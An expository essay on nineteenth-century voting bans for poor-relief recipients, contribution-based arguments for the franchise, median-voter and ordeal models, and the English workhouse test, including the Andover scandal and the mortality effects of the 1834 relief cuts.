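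Mill thought nearly all adults, including women, should have the vote, although he would have given the better educated extra votes. To reconcile this wide franchise with his rule that voters should pay tax, he proposed a small direct tax on every adult, so that everyone who voted for public spending would feel some of the cost.

Blackstone thought the poor would vote as somebody else told them to, whereas Mill thought recipients of relief would vote for what they themselves wanted. A secret ballot would therefore not address Mill's worry. Both worries apply at once only in special cases, such as when a politician buys votes with promises of relief.

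Scholars now call the idea that economic contributions give people a right to vote "contributivism". Hultin Rosenberg, Lind and colleagues (2024) separate two arguments for it in *Kontributivism*. The first, based on property, is that public money belongs to the people who paid it in, so they should decide how to use it. The second, based on reciprocity, is that those who contribute to a common effort, and only they, are entitled to benefit from what others put in and to decide how to share the results.

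If taxpayers are like shareholders, as the property argument holds, someone who pays a hundred times as much tax should presumably have a hundred times as many votes. The reciprocity argument avoids this problem, because people can do their part without all paying the same amount, but it needs an explanation of what counts as doing one's part.

Mill conceded that practically every labouring family paid indirect taxes when it bought tea, coffee or sugar, but he discounted these taxes because people hardly noticed paying them. The families still paid, though their not noticing may be a reason to make taxes more visible.

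Many recipients had also paid direct taxes. Suppose that the shoemaker who broke his wrist in 1839 lived in a parish with a poor rate of two shillings in the pound. On a house worth £12 a year, he would have paid 24 shillings annually, which is more than the 15 shillings he received in relief altogether, yet he lost his vote. A rule based on contributions would have weighed everything he had paid against the relief he received.

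Another difficulty is that lawmakers decide who pays tax. In mid-nineteenth-century Massachusetts, paying a poll tax of about 75 cents a year qualified most working men to vote. The state's highest court advised in 1844 that repealing the poll tax and keeping only property taxes would take the vote from men who owned no property.

Unpaid work raises the same question of what counts as a contribution. Pateman (1998) observes in *Contributing to Democracy* that William Beveridge, whose 1942 report laid the basis for the British welfare state, regarded mothers at home as doing vital work. By the 1990s, American welfare policy increasingly demanded paid employment even from single mothers of small children, and policymakers no longer treated raising children as a contribution.

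Pateman then asks whether democratic citizenship should depend on contributing at all. Hultin Rosenberg and colleagues argue that it should not, at least if democracy means that people get to shape the political decisions they live under. Paying tax to a state is neither necessary nor sufficient for being subject to its rule. By this standard, paupers had an unusually strong claim to vote, since public officials could decide what they ate and where they lived.

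Mill himself made much of this reply. Earlier in the same chapter he wrote that anyone who must pay, obey and perhaps fight is entitled to a say. He added that women, if anything, needed the vote more than men because they depended more on law and society for protection. It is hard to see why dependence should strengthen a woman's claim to the vote but cancel a pauper's.

Neo-republican philosophers define freedom as not being at the mercy of another's power, and they value democracy because it protects people from such power. This seems to favour letting relief recipients vote. However, Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg (2017), in *Freedom as Non-domination and Democratic Inclusion*, find that these philosophers have said much more about how democracy protects people than about whom it must include.

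These replies do not answer Mill's point about conflicts of interest, since people who live on public money have a stake in how much of it the state hands out. But ratepayers had a stake in keeping relief low, and nobody proposed to disfranchise them for it. When Mill's book came out, fewer than one person in twenty in England and Wales was on relief on an average day, so even if every adult recipient had voted, they could not have raised taxes without the support of many people who would have to pay them. Mill's objection would be stronger in a country where most voters lived on public money.

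### Contribution arguments today

The economist Friedrich Hayek probably came closest to a serious modern defence of exclusion. In the third volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1979), he took up "the old argument" that government employees and everyone who receives a pension or other support from government should have no vote. Pateman explains that Hayek thought their votes would express an interest in public money rather than an opinion. He applied the argument only to the chamber that would direct government spending in his model constitution, not to the one that would make general laws. His rule is more consistent than the old pauper bans because it treats a civil servant or a retired judge the same as a person on relief, but it would also exclude a large part of any modern electorate. Pateman thought in 1998 that few people, if any, still wanted to take the vote from welfare recipients.

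Politicians now use contribution arguments mostly to widen the vote. In March 2022, for example, a member of the House of Lords sought to start a discussion by proposing an amendment that would give people liable for tax a vote in local elections. The member invoked the Boston Tea Party in the speech (Parallel Parliament, *Elections Bill Debate*, 2022).

In *No representation without taxation*, Malkopoulou and Nefs (2025) studied parliamentary debates in Italy, Britain, France and Germany since 2010 and found that centre-left and progressive parties typically made such arguments on behalf of immigrants. The parties cited contributions including taxes, pension payments, voluntary work, population growth and even Olympic medals. These arguments are well meant but risky. If an immigrant deserves the vote because she pays tax, it is unclear whether she still deserves it after she loses her job.

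The slogan "no taxation without representation" also does not justify denying the vote to people who pay no tax. It means only that everyone who pays tax should have a vote. The history behind the slogan is disputed too. Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, argues that representation in pre-modern Europe emerged where states were already strong, and that it began as a legal obligation, not a right. Many scholars have assumed that weak rulers granted it because they needed revenue.

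The exclusionary version is absent from party programmes but has some public support. Hultin Rosenberg and Wejryd (2022), in *Attitudes toward competing voting-right requirements*, tested it with a conjoint experiment on a nationally representative sample of US citizens. Conjoint experiments show people packages of randomly varied features to estimate how much each feature affects their choices. A taxpayer requirement and a residence requirement each had support from a considerable proportion of respondents. A majority in every sociodemographic group backed the existing citizenship requirement.

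Hultin Rosenberg and colleagues then ran surveys in Sweden, Britain, Germany, France and Italy. Support for an economic contribution requirement was about as high as support for a residence requirement, the rule most democratic theorists prefer. Many self-described supporters of democracy held views about who should vote that were incompatible with one another's.

These results do not support bringing back pauper bans. A cashier who receives food aid and pays tax on her wages would keep her vote under a taxpayers-only rule. Someone who favours such a rule may be thinking of a tax evader or a person who lives abroad, and might well object to taking the vote from a retired neighbour on benefits.

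## Who gained: taxpayers, voters and the cost of relief

Defenders of the pauper bans talked mostly about independence and fairness. In Andersen and colleagues' account, the people who voted also paid for relief, and since they never expected to need it themselves, they could save money by making others reluctant to claim it. The defenders could still have been sincere, since a ratepayer could believe that paupers lacked independence and also be glad that his rates had gone down.

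Andersen and colleagues expect the first extensions of the vote to have reduced spending on the poor. Most economists expect a country to spend more on the poor when more people can vote, although they too usually reason from a model in which the median voter decides.

### The median voter

Suppose a country chooses its tax rate by majority vote. The median voter is the one with the middle income. If richer people want lower taxes and poorer people want higher ones, the median voter's preferred rate will beat any other, because at least half the voters will prefer it to any higher rate and at least half will prefer it to any lower one.

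*A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) uses this idea to explain why governments grow. In the model, the state taxes everyone at the same rate and pays everyone the same amount, so anyone with a below-average income gets back more than they pay. These people still don't want a 100 percent tax, because high taxes discourage work and leave less to share out.

In a simple example, five households have incomes of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 150, which average 60. A 10 percent tax raises 30, and each household gets an equal share of 6. The household with 40 pays 4 and gains 2, and the two poorer households gain more, so the tax has a majority when all five can vote. If only the richest three can vote, the median voter is the household with 60, which pays 6 and gets 6 back. If the tax discourages even a little work, that household loses and votes no. Extending the vote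 to the two poorest households therefore creates a majority for redistribution.

But poor relief did not go to everyone. If the whole 30 goes to the poorest household, the household with 40 pays 4 and gets nothing, so it opposes the tax even though its income is well below average. If all five households vote, relief loses four to one, unless some of the four think they could be the poorest household next year.

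In a later summary, Meltzer and Richard write that extending the vote raises spending if it adds voters who benefit from redistribution. A new voter who pays for relief and has no prospect of receiving it adds a vote against more spending.

### When ratepayers rule

Andersen and colleagues begin with countries that had state-financed poor relief long before mass democracy. Control of the government then passed to a parliament elected only by the better-off. Political scientists call such a system a competitive oligarchy, in which real elections decide who governs but poorer people have no part in them.

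The median voter in a competitive oligarchy is typically a landowner, a substantial farmer or a man with a business. He pays the poor rate every year and never expects to ask for relief, so he wants to spend less on it. He could vote to reduce the payments, or to make relief so unattractive that fewer people apply, as the loss of rights does. A man who can just about manage with help from his brother will not apply, and the parish saves the whole cost of supporting him.

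The median voter loses nothing from the penalty as long as he stays off relief. The penalty is also cheaper for the authorities than investigating every applicant, because people with an alternative will often not apply. But some people who badly need help may also not apply, because they cannot bear to lose their home or their standing.

### One voter's sums

A simple inequality sets out the choice. It is an illustration and does not come from Andersen and colleagues. A self-interested voter favours the penalty when

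**t × ΔB > p × L**

Here *t* is the voter's share of the tax bill, *ΔB* is the amount by which the penalty would reduce spending on relief, *p* is the chance that the voter will ever claim relief, and *L* is the loss, in money, he would suffer if he did. Both sides must cover the same period, such as the rest of his life.

Suppose that a voter pays one thousandth of the bill (t = 0.001) and that the penalty would cut spending by £2,000, saving him £2. Suppose too that losing his rights would be as bad for him as losing £50. If his chance of ever claiming is 2 percent (p = 0.02), his expected loss is £1, so he favours the penalty. He would oppose it if his chance were above 4 percent, the point at which his expected loss equals the £2 saving. At 20 percent (p = 0.2), for example, his expected loss is £10.

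A labourer could realistically face a 20 percent chance of going on relief, given how many English people did so at some point. He was more likely than a farmer to incur the penalty, and he stood to save less from it because he paid less in rates.

The inequality leaves out sympathy. Someone with no chance of claiming relief might still object to taking away a neighbour's vote. Lindert (2013), in *Private Welfare and the Welfare State*, reports that people are more willing to support others who resemble them, through both private giving and taxes. He also thinks the two world wars and the Depression strengthened the sense that anyone could fall on hard times. Those shocks would have raised many voters' estimates of *p* and made them care more about other people's losses.

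*ΔB* poses a more awkward problem, because a threat to take away the vote can deter only people who have one. Where labourers could not vote anyway, the ban would have saved ratepayers almost nothing, and most of the deterrence must have come from other penalties, such as confinement in a workhouse or the loss of belongings. The theory therefore fits those penalties better than it fits disenfranchisement, at least while the electorate was small.

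### Four countries

Andersen and colleagues compare England, Denmark, Norway and Prussia, which they chose as standard examples of the types of welfare state that later developed in Europe.

England and Denmark had unequal land ownership and restricted voting rights, and both attached heavy penalties to relief. England had the workhouse and the borough voting ban of 1832, while Denmark had its debt rule for voters and made it harder for recipients to marry.

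Land ownership was more equal in Norway, so the typical voter there was closer to the people on relief. In a stylised example, two parishes each have a hundred households, and a penalty would save each parish £300. In the first, ten big farmers pay all the rates and the other ninety households own no land. Each farmer would save £30 and has a 2 percent chance of losing £50, an expected loss of £1, so he votes for the penalty. In the second, eighty smallholders share the bill. Each would save £3.75, but a couple of bad harvests could ruin him. He has a 20 percent chance of losing £50, an expected loss of £10, so he votes against the penalty. The distribution of land might therefore matter even if both parishes have the same rules about who can vote.

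Prussia also had large estates and an old system of poor relief. From the middle of the century it had an elected parliament, with votes weighted by how much tax people paid. But the king appointed the ministers, who could stay in office without a majority. Propertied voters did not control the government, so they could not use it to cut their own rates in the way Andersen and colleagues describe.

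This pattern fits the theory, but four countries are too few to establish it. Norway differed from England in many ways besides land, including its size, its industry and how much relief there was to cut. Almost any account that mentions both land and elections could fit four cases. A stronger test would compare many districts that had the same national laws but different distributions of land.

The timing is also a problem, because the people who gained the vote through England's 1832 Reform Act and Denmark's constitution did not choose the bans on relief recipients that came with these measures. The Parliament that passed the Reform Act had been elected under the older rules, and the assembly that wrote Denmark's constitution finished its work before anyone had voted under it. Propertied men dominated the old English electorate too, so the English ban still fits the general idea that ratepayers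 made the rules. The English case that *widening* the vote had an effect rests more on the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834, which the reformed Parliament passed and which led to sharp cuts in relief.

Denmark's electorate was also not especially narrow. The 1849 constitution gave the vote to men of 30 and over with their own household, including many small farmers. But most of these men probably paid towards relief, and a farmer with ten acres may have seen himself as a ratepayer rather than a future pauper.

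### The fall in Danish relief

Figures for the share of the Danish population on relief, which Andersen and colleagues use as evidence, show a clear decline.

| Year | Share of Danes on relief |
|---|---|
| 1787 | 3.2% |
| 1834 | 3.6% |
| 1860 | 2.0% |
| 1890 | 1.8% |

The share rose slightly under the absolute monarchy, but by 1860, eleven years after the constitution, it was little more than half its 1834 level. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if propertied voters made relief harder to accept.

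There is no figure between 1834 and 1860, however, so the decline could have started well before 1849. Economic growth is an alternative explanation, because fewer people need relief when there is more work and wages are higher. But growth alone does not fit the later figures well, since the share barely changed between 1860 and 1890 while the economy kept growing. Growth and deterrence may both have contributed to the earlier fall, and the people still on relief in 1860 may have been mainly the old and the sick, few of whom would have left relief because of better wages or a harsher rule.

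Lindert's *Poor relief before the Welfare State* (1998) finds that richer countries gave the poor a larger share of national income than poorer ones did, but that this share did not rise as countries grew richer over the nineteenth century. *Interpreting the Puzzles of Early Poor Relief*, a chapter of his book *Growing Public* (2004), describes the stagnation of relief in many countries between 1820 and 1880 as a general puzzle. Denmark's decline may therefore have had causes that were not specific to Denmark. The comparison is loose, because spending as a share of income can fall while the number of recipients stays the same.

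A penalty that deterred everyone from claiming relief would produce the same figures as a boom that ended poverty. To tell them apart, one would need to know, for example, whether the people who stopped claiming found work, moved in with relatives or went hungry. They are unlikely to have lived on charity. Lindert (2013) puts the giving of officially monitored English charities at less than 0.4 percent of national income, a fraction of what poor relief cost before 1834, and only part of the giving went to the poor.

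### Bans that came with the mass vote

Relief recipients lost the vote in both Norway and Prussia, even though land was distributed relatively equally in Norway and propertied voters did not control Prussia. Norway's ban of 1898 and the German ban of 1869, which applied in Prussia, were both part of laws that gave the vote to most other men aged 25 and over. A propertied electorate trying to lower its local taxes cannot explain either ban. Defenders of the theory have to treat the bans as attempts to limit the political power of workers, who were about to become a majority of voters.

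This second motive differs from saving money through deterrence, because taking away recipients' votes can block higher spending even if it discourages no one from claiming relief. For example, a district might have 1,000 voters, of whom 520 want more generous relief and 480 do not. If 60 of the 520 are on relief and lose their votes, the side that wants more generous relief loses by 480 to 460.

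Some evidence from Germany supports this interpretation. The liberals of 1849 had first wanted to exclude workers too, so the ban looks like a remnant of a broader attempt to keep workers from voting. But the 1869 law largely repeated the wording of 1849, so its drafters may just have copied a familiar clause.

A pauper ban was also a rather weak way to shrink the workers' vote in normal times. In Finland it excluded only around 2 percent of people of voting age. It could matter much more in a strike or a slump, as it did for the Merthyr stone-breakers. Anyone who wanted to use relief for this purpose would have had to rely on strikes, slumps or very close elections.

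The timing was similar in the United States and Japan, which typically barred relief recipients from voting as they dropped property or tax qualifications. Politicians have little reason to write such a ban until they let poorer people vote. The history of the voting bans therefore supports the second motive better than the first. The ratepayer's wish to save money is still a good explanation for the workhouse and other penalties on people who had no vote to lose.

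### Taxpayers who wanted relief

In rural England, the people who paid for relief did not always have an interest in cutting it. Econlib's *Politics and Welfare* explains that relief could subsidise farmers who hired labour. Where farms needed many more workers in summer than in winter, farmers could lay men off after the harvest and let the parish support them until spring. The subsidy was larger when people who hired no labour paid a larger share of the poor rate. In the pasture-farming north and west, where farmers needed about the same number of workers all year, fewer able-bodied labourers received relief.

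Suppose it costs £100 to keep a village's labourers through the winter. If the parish pays, the farmers who employ them contribute £70 through the poor rate, and shopkeepers, the parson and small family farms contribute the other £30. If relief ended and the farmers wanted the men to stay, they would have to pay the whole £100 themselves. Ending relief would therefore cost these farmers £30, even though they are the largest ratepayers in the parish.

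For such voters, the right-hand side of the inequality needs another term, equal to whatever they would lose as employers. This could help explain why English relief grew so large while local ratepayers controlled it. It may also help explain another of Lindert's puzzles, why central governments had to be the ones to limit relief. Farmers who benefited had influence in their own vestries, while the people who paid and got nothing back were scattered across many parishes and may have found it easier to get their way in Parliament.

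It is also unclear how much ratepayers gained from strictness. Lindert (2013) finds that administration often took 25 percent of spending on relief in workhouses and poorhouses, because the authorities had to house, feed and supervise everyone inside. Public pension schemes in rich countries now spend less than 3 percent on administration. A strict system could still save money by scaring enough people away, but it cost more for each person it helped.

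Employers may have lost in another way. Drawing on research into diets in eighteenth- and early nineteenth-century England and France, Lindert argues that more food would have let the poorest tenth or fifth of the population work more and better. If he is right, the cuts of 1834 and 1870 made the country somewhat poorer, contrary to the familiar argument that relief encouraged idleness. Lindert acknowledges that he is assuming relief reached people as extra food. Even if it did, a ratepayer who hired nobody would still have had reason to support the cuts, since he would have paid for the food while somebody else benefited from the work.

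### When poorer people could vote

Lindert's overall account seems to contradict Andersen and colleagues. He argues that powerful elites held back public spending on schools, health and family support for generations, even where the government could afford it and the returns were high. As the vote spread and the ballot became secret, people with middle and lower incomes gained control over fiscal decisions, and social spending rose, though slowly at first. Even in 1930, no country spent as much as 5 percent of its GDP on public social programmes.

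The two accounts are compatible if the effect depends on who gains the vote. Prosperous farmers and shopkeepers pay for relief and don't expect to use it, while labourers might need it themselves. Andersen and colleagues focus mainly on extending the vote to the first group, and Lindert's long-run account depends on extending it to the second.

The English poor law offers a good test because its electoral rules changed in 1894. After 1834, ratepayers elected the boards of guardians that ran relief, but people with more property had more votes, candidates needed property to stand, the ballot was not secret, and unelected magistrates also sat on the boards. Chapman (2026), in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality*, explains that these arrangements let landowners control relief spending until the reform abolished them. Using annual data from 1884 to 1905, he finds that relief spending rose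 more after the reform where incomes had been more unequal, as Meltzer and Richard's model predicts. It rose less where landed elites held political power, which suggests that they kept some influence even after losing their formal advantages.

This is better evidence than a comparison of four countries, because all the boards were under the same national law and went through the same reform. It supports the claim that relief stayed low partly because propertied people controlled it. It also shows that spending could rise while paupers were still banned from voting for Parliament. The new influence presumably came from people who were poor enough to worry about needing relief but were not yet receiving it.

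Other studies give less support to the idea that wider voting brings redistribution. Aidt and others looked for breaks in the United Kingdom's historical series for the franchise and for taxes and spending, and found no compelling evidence that one led to the other. But they studied central government, and relief was a local matter. Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017) note in *Inequality and the Size of Government* that researchers have often failed to find the link between inequality and larger government that Meltzer and Richard predicted.

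Poor voters do not always want more spending. *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England* (Chapman, 2024) tracks 150 towns from 1867 to 1900. Spending was highest where about half of all men could vote. Beyond that point, extending the vote to more men was associated with lower spending, by up to about 25 percent of the median. Taxes and spending also grew more slowly in towns where national reforms in 1869–78 had given poor people the vote. Aidt, Daunton and Dutta (2010) got different results from similar data, and Chapman attributes the difference to his larger data set.

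Chapman argues that very poor people voted against paying for other things because they needed their money for food and other essentials. Town councils could not legally provide welfare, so most of their spending went on water, sewers and streets. A labourer might well vote against a new sewer but for more generous relief, since the sewer would cost him money now and the relief might feed his family if he lost his job. A Norwegian smallholder could have faced a similar conflict over relief itself, because he was more likely than a rich farmer to need it, but a rise in the poor rate also hurt him more.

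All of these studies measure taxes and spending. To find out whether voters supported the penalties because the penalties saved money, a historian would need to compare places that could choose how harshly to treat people on relief. Finland's local election boards had some choice in practice, because the law never defined "occasional" relief. If the theory is right, boards should have struck more recipients off the voter list where a few large landowners paid most of the poor rate, and fewer where most families paid it but also worried about needing relief themselves.

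## Workhouses and the loss of liberty, property and family life

Few of the English labourers who needed relief in 1834 had a parliamentary vote, so a voting ban could do little to deter them from applying. The workhouse took away things that even a man without a vote had, such as his pipe, his evenings and the company of his wife. The royal commission behind the Poor Law Amendment Act intended these losses to separate people who truly needed relief from those who could manage without it, without officials having to investigate anyone.

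### A test that needed no inquiry

Under the old system, an overseer had to judge whether an applicant was destitute. The overseer often did not know what the applicant had earned the previous week, and might be afraid of him or sell him groceries. The *Poor Law Commissioners' Report of 1834* (Online Library of Liberty) attributes much of the growth in relief to fraud by claimants and to officials who lacked the knowledge or courage to refuse them.

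The commissioners' remedy was a principle that became known as less eligibility, where "eligible" meant desirable. As quoted by The Victorian Web, a pauper's situation must not be "really or apparently as eligible" as that of the poorest labourer who lived without relief. The workhouse test put this into practice. The parish would offer an able-bodied applicant only a place in the workhouse. If he refused, it would presume he had some other way to live, and if he accepted, it would conclude he was destitute. The commissioners called this a "self-acting test" and thought it would remove the need to investigate able-bodied applicants or hear their appeals.

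The commissioners wanted to deter people through discipline rather than hunger. They noted that inmates generally ate better than labourers living nearby, which was hard to avoid because the poorest labourers had so little to eat. At Southwell in Nottinghamshire, one of the commissioners' model parishes, the workhouse governor had orders to separate men from women, keep inmates in and visitors out, ban beer and smoking, find everyone work, and feed them well. He gave young men who arrived threatening trouble bones or stones to break. The commissioners believed that old and feeble people would find such a place comfortable, while idle people would find it intolerable.

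They had plenty of supporting figures. Southwell spent £13,929 on relief in the ten years before the change and £4,005 in the ten years after. In the London parish of Marylebone, officials offered 900 able-bodied paupers stone-breaking work that could earn them 10 to 18 shillings a week, and only 85 stayed. In Salford, men stopped asking for relief whenever a load of stone arrived and came back when it ran out. The vestry clerk of Islington said that having paupers grind corn sometimes cost more than the corn was worth, but that the parish still saved money because the mill kept people away.

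The commissioners treated nearly all these departures as proof that people had not needed help. In villages, witnesses could sometimes say where people had gone. A Mr Baker of Uley in Gloucestershire had a list of more than 1,000 former recipients who now lived mainly by their own work, but he had introduced the new system there, so he was hardly neutral. The commissioners admitted that witnesses in large towns could seldom do more than guess.

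Baker also mentioned a woman in distress who refused to enter the workhouse. She said her family would live much better inside, but she did not want them among the other inmates, whose character she thought very bad. Under the test, her refusal meant that she was not in need, even though she was.

The commissioners accepted that their rule would sometimes cause hardship. They thought every exception would let in a whole class of fraudulent claims, so they left the hard cases to private charity. By Lindert's estimates, English charities had far too little money to cover them.

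Parliament left the workhouse test to a Poor Law Commission rather than writing it into the Act. According to the extracts in *The New Poor Law, 14 August 1834* (Gash, 1973), the Commission had three members, who could decide on what terms able-bodied people might receive relief outside a workhouse. It could also order a union to build a workhouse if a majority of the union's guardians, or of its ratepayers and owners, consented. In the industrial north and midlands the test soon proved unworkable, because a slump could put more people out of work at once than any workhouse could hold. In 1837 the Commission let Nottingham give relief outside the workhouse.

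### The economics of ordeals

Economists now call a burden of this sort an ordeal. The standard source is Nichols and Zeckhauser's *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982). Eyal and Herlitz, in their introduction to a collection of articles on the ethics of ordeals, quote its definition of ordeals as non-financial "deadweight costs to qualify for a transfer". "Deadweight" means that nobody benefits from the claimant's loss, as with an hour spent in a queue. In their example, a benefit is worth 100 units of well-being to one person and 10 to another. An ordeal that reduces a claimant's well-being by 11 units deters the second person, while the first still claims, for a net gain of 89.

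Besley and Coate (1992), in *Workfare versus Welfare*, worked out when unpaid labour can serve this purpose. In their model, a government wants to bring everyone up to a minimum income as cheaply as possible but cannot tell who can earn a good wage.

Suppose a town has 100 people, all working six days a week. Twenty of them can earn 1 shilling a day and the other eighty can earn 2. The town wants everyone to have at least 10 shillings a week. The poor workers earn 6, so they each need 4 more. If the town offers 4 shillings to anyone who claims to be poor, all 100 will claim, at a cost of 400 shillings. If it instead offers 8 shillings to anyone who breaks stones for four days, a poor worker can earn 2 shillings in the remaining two days and reach 10. A better-paid worker would give up 8 shillings in wages for 8 shillings in relief, so he has no reason to apply. Only the twenty poor workers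 claim, and the town pays 160 shillings.

The town pays each poor worker twice as much as before, because stone-breaking takes up time in which he could have earned wages. If 60 of the 100 people were poor, the work scheme would cost 480 shillings and the simple cash payment would be cheaper. In general, a sufficient condition for the work requirement to save money is

**a_L < (1 − γ) × a_H**

where *a_L* and *a_H* are the low and high wages and *γ* is the share of people who are poor. In the example, the scheme saves money as long as fewer than half the people are poor.

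The argument depends on officials not knowing what each person is able to earn. If they knew, a work requirement would be pure waste, and it is less useful even if they can see only people's actual incomes. An English parish in 1834 had no payroll records or income tax returns for labourers, so the commissioners had a better case for an ordeal than a government with good data would have.

Supporters of the workhouse also hoped that harsh terms would make people save, learn a trade or marry later to avoid becoming paupers. Besley and Coate find that a moderate work requirement gives people no more reason to do so. A man who would have worked six days anyway is no worse off if he works two of them for the parish and the parish replaces his lost wages. For a requirement to pay for itself by deterring people, it has to be so heavy that relief is barely better than no relief. Besley and Coate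 see the English workhouse as an example of this logic. But anything slightly harsher drives away people who need help, and they note that many critics think the workhouse was too harsh for many of the poor.

Their model assumes that poor people are able to work and that low wages are what make them poor. It leaves out people such as widows with small children and men with bad backs. An ordeal such as the workhouse selects the right people only if it is easier to bear, relative to the benefit, for those who need help most. Suppose relief is worth 100 units to a widow, but living apart from her children would do her 120 units of harm. Relief is worth 10 units to a single man who could find work if he tried, and the workhouse would do him 5 units of harm. He would enter the workhouse and she would not, even though she needs relief more.

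Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, found a similar pattern when US Social Security offices closed, which made it harder to apply for disability benefits. Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10 percent, but the number of recipients fell by 16 percent. If 50 of every 100 applicants had succeeded before the closures, only 42 of the remaining 90 would have succeeded afterwards, so the people who were deterred from applying were more likely than average to qualify. In their appendix, they show that the standard model itself predicts worse targeting if the burden falls more heavily on less able people, for example because the forms are hard to understand.

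Mild ordeals can help direct aid to poorer people. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* (Hanna, Alatas and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in 400 Indonesian villages with a cash programme for poor families. Making people come and apply produced a poorer group of recipients than having officials assess them at home, but moving the application site further away discouraged rich and poor about equally. A trip to a village office is a much smaller sacrifice than entering a workhouse, so this result gives little support to the workhouse test.

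### What a family gave up at the door

Nobody had to enter a workhouse, and an inmate could leave after giving notice. But at Uley, a man who asked to leave after a few hours had to wait until the next day because he had missed the noon deadline. An able-bodied father who left generally had to take his family with him, so he could not leave them there to be fed while he looked for work. A man who walked out in the workhouse uniform could go to prison for stealing it.

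Workhouse staff put men, women, boys and girls in separate wards and yards. Very young children might stay with their mothers, but husbands and wives might see each other only across the dining hall or chapel. In 1847 Parliament gave couples over 60 the right to live together. Younger couples still had to choose between relief and living as a family, whatever had made them poor.

Inmates also lost control of their labour and got no wages. Men broke stones or picked oakum, pulling old rope apart so that shipbuilders could reuse the fibres. Women did much of the cleaning and washing. A witness from Falmouth told the commissioners that a workhouse should not try to make a profit, because every shilling it earned would come at the expense of a labourer outside. He thought only extreme necessity would make anyone accept help if it required "the surrender of their free agency".

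People handed over their own clothes when they entered the workhouse, but the greater loss was often the home they had left. A family that gave up a rented cottage and sold its furniture and tools would find it harder to start again, so passing the workhouse test could make people poorer. The ordeal models omit this effect because in them the burden ends once the claimant has borne it.

A man who entered a workhouse lost the vote if he had it, and after 1832 anyone who died there could be dissected if no one claimed the body. English law had previously set aside only the bodies of hanged murderers for dissection. The Anatomy Act of 1832 let whoever had lawful possession of a body give it to an anatomy school, unless a relative objected or the dead person had objected in writing or in front of two witnesses. This gave parish and workhouse officials a legal way to dispose of unclaimed bodies.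 Some people went unclaimed because they had no family, and others because their families could not pay for a funeral. Many poor people still saw dissection as a punishment for murder, and now they could face it for being destitute.

### Andover

Inmates of the workhouse at Andover in Hampshire had to crush bones for fertiliser. In 1845 Hugh Mundy, one of the guardians, reported that hungry men were eating the marrow and gristle from the bones. The rest of the board did little, so he told Thomas Wakley, an MP and the founder of the medical journal *The Lancet*, who raised it in the House of Commons that August.

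The Poor Law Commission sent Henry Parker, its assistant commissioner for the district, who found the reports largely true. The master, Colin McDougal, a former army sergeant, had been stealing the inmates' food, so they were getting less than even the official diet allowed. McDougal resigned. The Commission then forced out Parker, who defended himself in public. A select committee of the Commons investigated in 1846 and condemned both the Commission's conduct and the running of the workhouse.

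The master at Andover was brutal, but almost everyone who should have stopped him had a reason not to look closely. The guardians answered to the ratepayers who elected them, and ratepayers wanted low rates. The Commission had only a handful of assistant commissioners to inspect unions all over the country. Inmates could complain, but they depended on the master for their food. Because the workhouse was meant to be unpleasant, an official who heard that people hated it could easily conclude that it was working. The commissioners of 1834 had limited how comfortable workhouses could be and had promised good food, but nobody enforced that promise at Andover.

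The Commission banned bone-crushing in workhouses. In 1847 Parliament replaced the Commission, which had been outside direct ministerial control, with a Poor Law Board whose president could sit in Parliament and answer questions there, but the workhouse test remained. *The Workhouse* (1992) describes how upper- and middle-class people typically accepted the new law but disliked many aspects of the test, an inconsistency that lasted for the rest of the century. Working-class opposition was more direct. In the eastern counties people sometimes burned hayricks or maimed cattle, and in towns crowds gathered at the workhouse in times of unemployment to demand outdoor relief.

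### What the harsh offer saved

Unions built over 500 workhouses in the decades after 1834. Between 1830–32 and 1840, relief spending fell by almost half as a share of national income and by about a third in cash terms.

Keeping someone in a workhouse cost about three times as much as giving them relief at home, so the savings did not come from running workhouses cheaply. Gash's totals for 1841 imply a smaller gap. The authorities spent £892,000 on 192,000 workhouse inmates, about £4 13s each, and nearly £3 million on 1,108,000 people outside, about £2 14s each. However, those totals do not show how long each person received help, and stays of only a few weeks would lower the average for workhouse inmates.

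If a workhouse place cost three times as much as relief at home, a union saved money only when more than two-thirds of the people offered a place refused it. Suppose 30 people each cost £5 a year at home, £150 in total. In the workhouse they would cost £15 each, so the union would spend more than before if more than ten accepted. The union therefore had a financial interest in refusals, whatever the reason for them.

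The 1834 commissioners had promised that reform would do more than save money. They thought generous relief made labourers idle and kept too many of them in villages without work, while high poor rates discouraged landowners from investing. The worry was reasonable, since a man with three children in Stradbroke, Suffolk, was entitled to 12s 3d a week, while a farm labourer's wage was 8s. Clark and Page tested whether villages gained when the payments fell in *Welfare Reform, 1834* (2008).

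Clark and Page relied on the fact that the reform cut relief much more in some parishes than in others. In parishes that had paid more than £0.60 a year per inhabitant, average relief fell from £1.07 to £0.68. In the rest it hardly changed, from £0.42 to £0.40. They then looked at land rents. Since the poor rate fell mainly on land, a farmer who paid less in rates could afford to pay more rent. If relief had simply moved money from landowners to the poor, cutting it by £1 should have raised rents by £1. If relief had also damaged the local economy, rents should have risen by more.

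In about 2,200 rural parishes, their preferred estimate was that rents rose by only 25p for each £1 saved on relief. They think the likeliest explanation is that much of the relief had been topping up wages, so farmers had to pay their men more once it stopped. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from a fall of about 40p to a rise of about 90p. It also depends on the controls used, and without those for things like population density, the estimated rise is about £1.04. Even that is roughly what one would expect if relief had simply transferred money without harming the economy, although its margin of error is wide enough to allow for some harm.

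Population figures from nearly 7,000 parishes also suggest that relief had not been keeping surplus labourers in the countryside. If it had, labourers should have left the parishes with the deepest cuts, but Clark and Page found no significant effect on population. Their best estimate is that a cut worth 5 percent of local wages, twice the average cut, would have reduced a parish's population by 0.7 percent over ten years.

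The cuts may also have led to more deaths. Green, Geisler Mesevage and colleagues, in *The New Poor Law and the Health of the Population of England*, estimate that each 10 percent fall in relief spending was associated with a rise of 1.5 to 2 percent in deaths in early childhood. For the 1834 reform as a whole, this implies 8 to 10 percent more such deaths in rural areas, and a fall of 2 to 4 percent in life expectancy at birth. These are associations, and the parishes with the largest cuts may have had other problems that raised deaths. But small children were not the idle paupers the commissioners had in mind, and we would expect more of them to die if many of the families who stayed out of the workhouse were like the woman at Uley.

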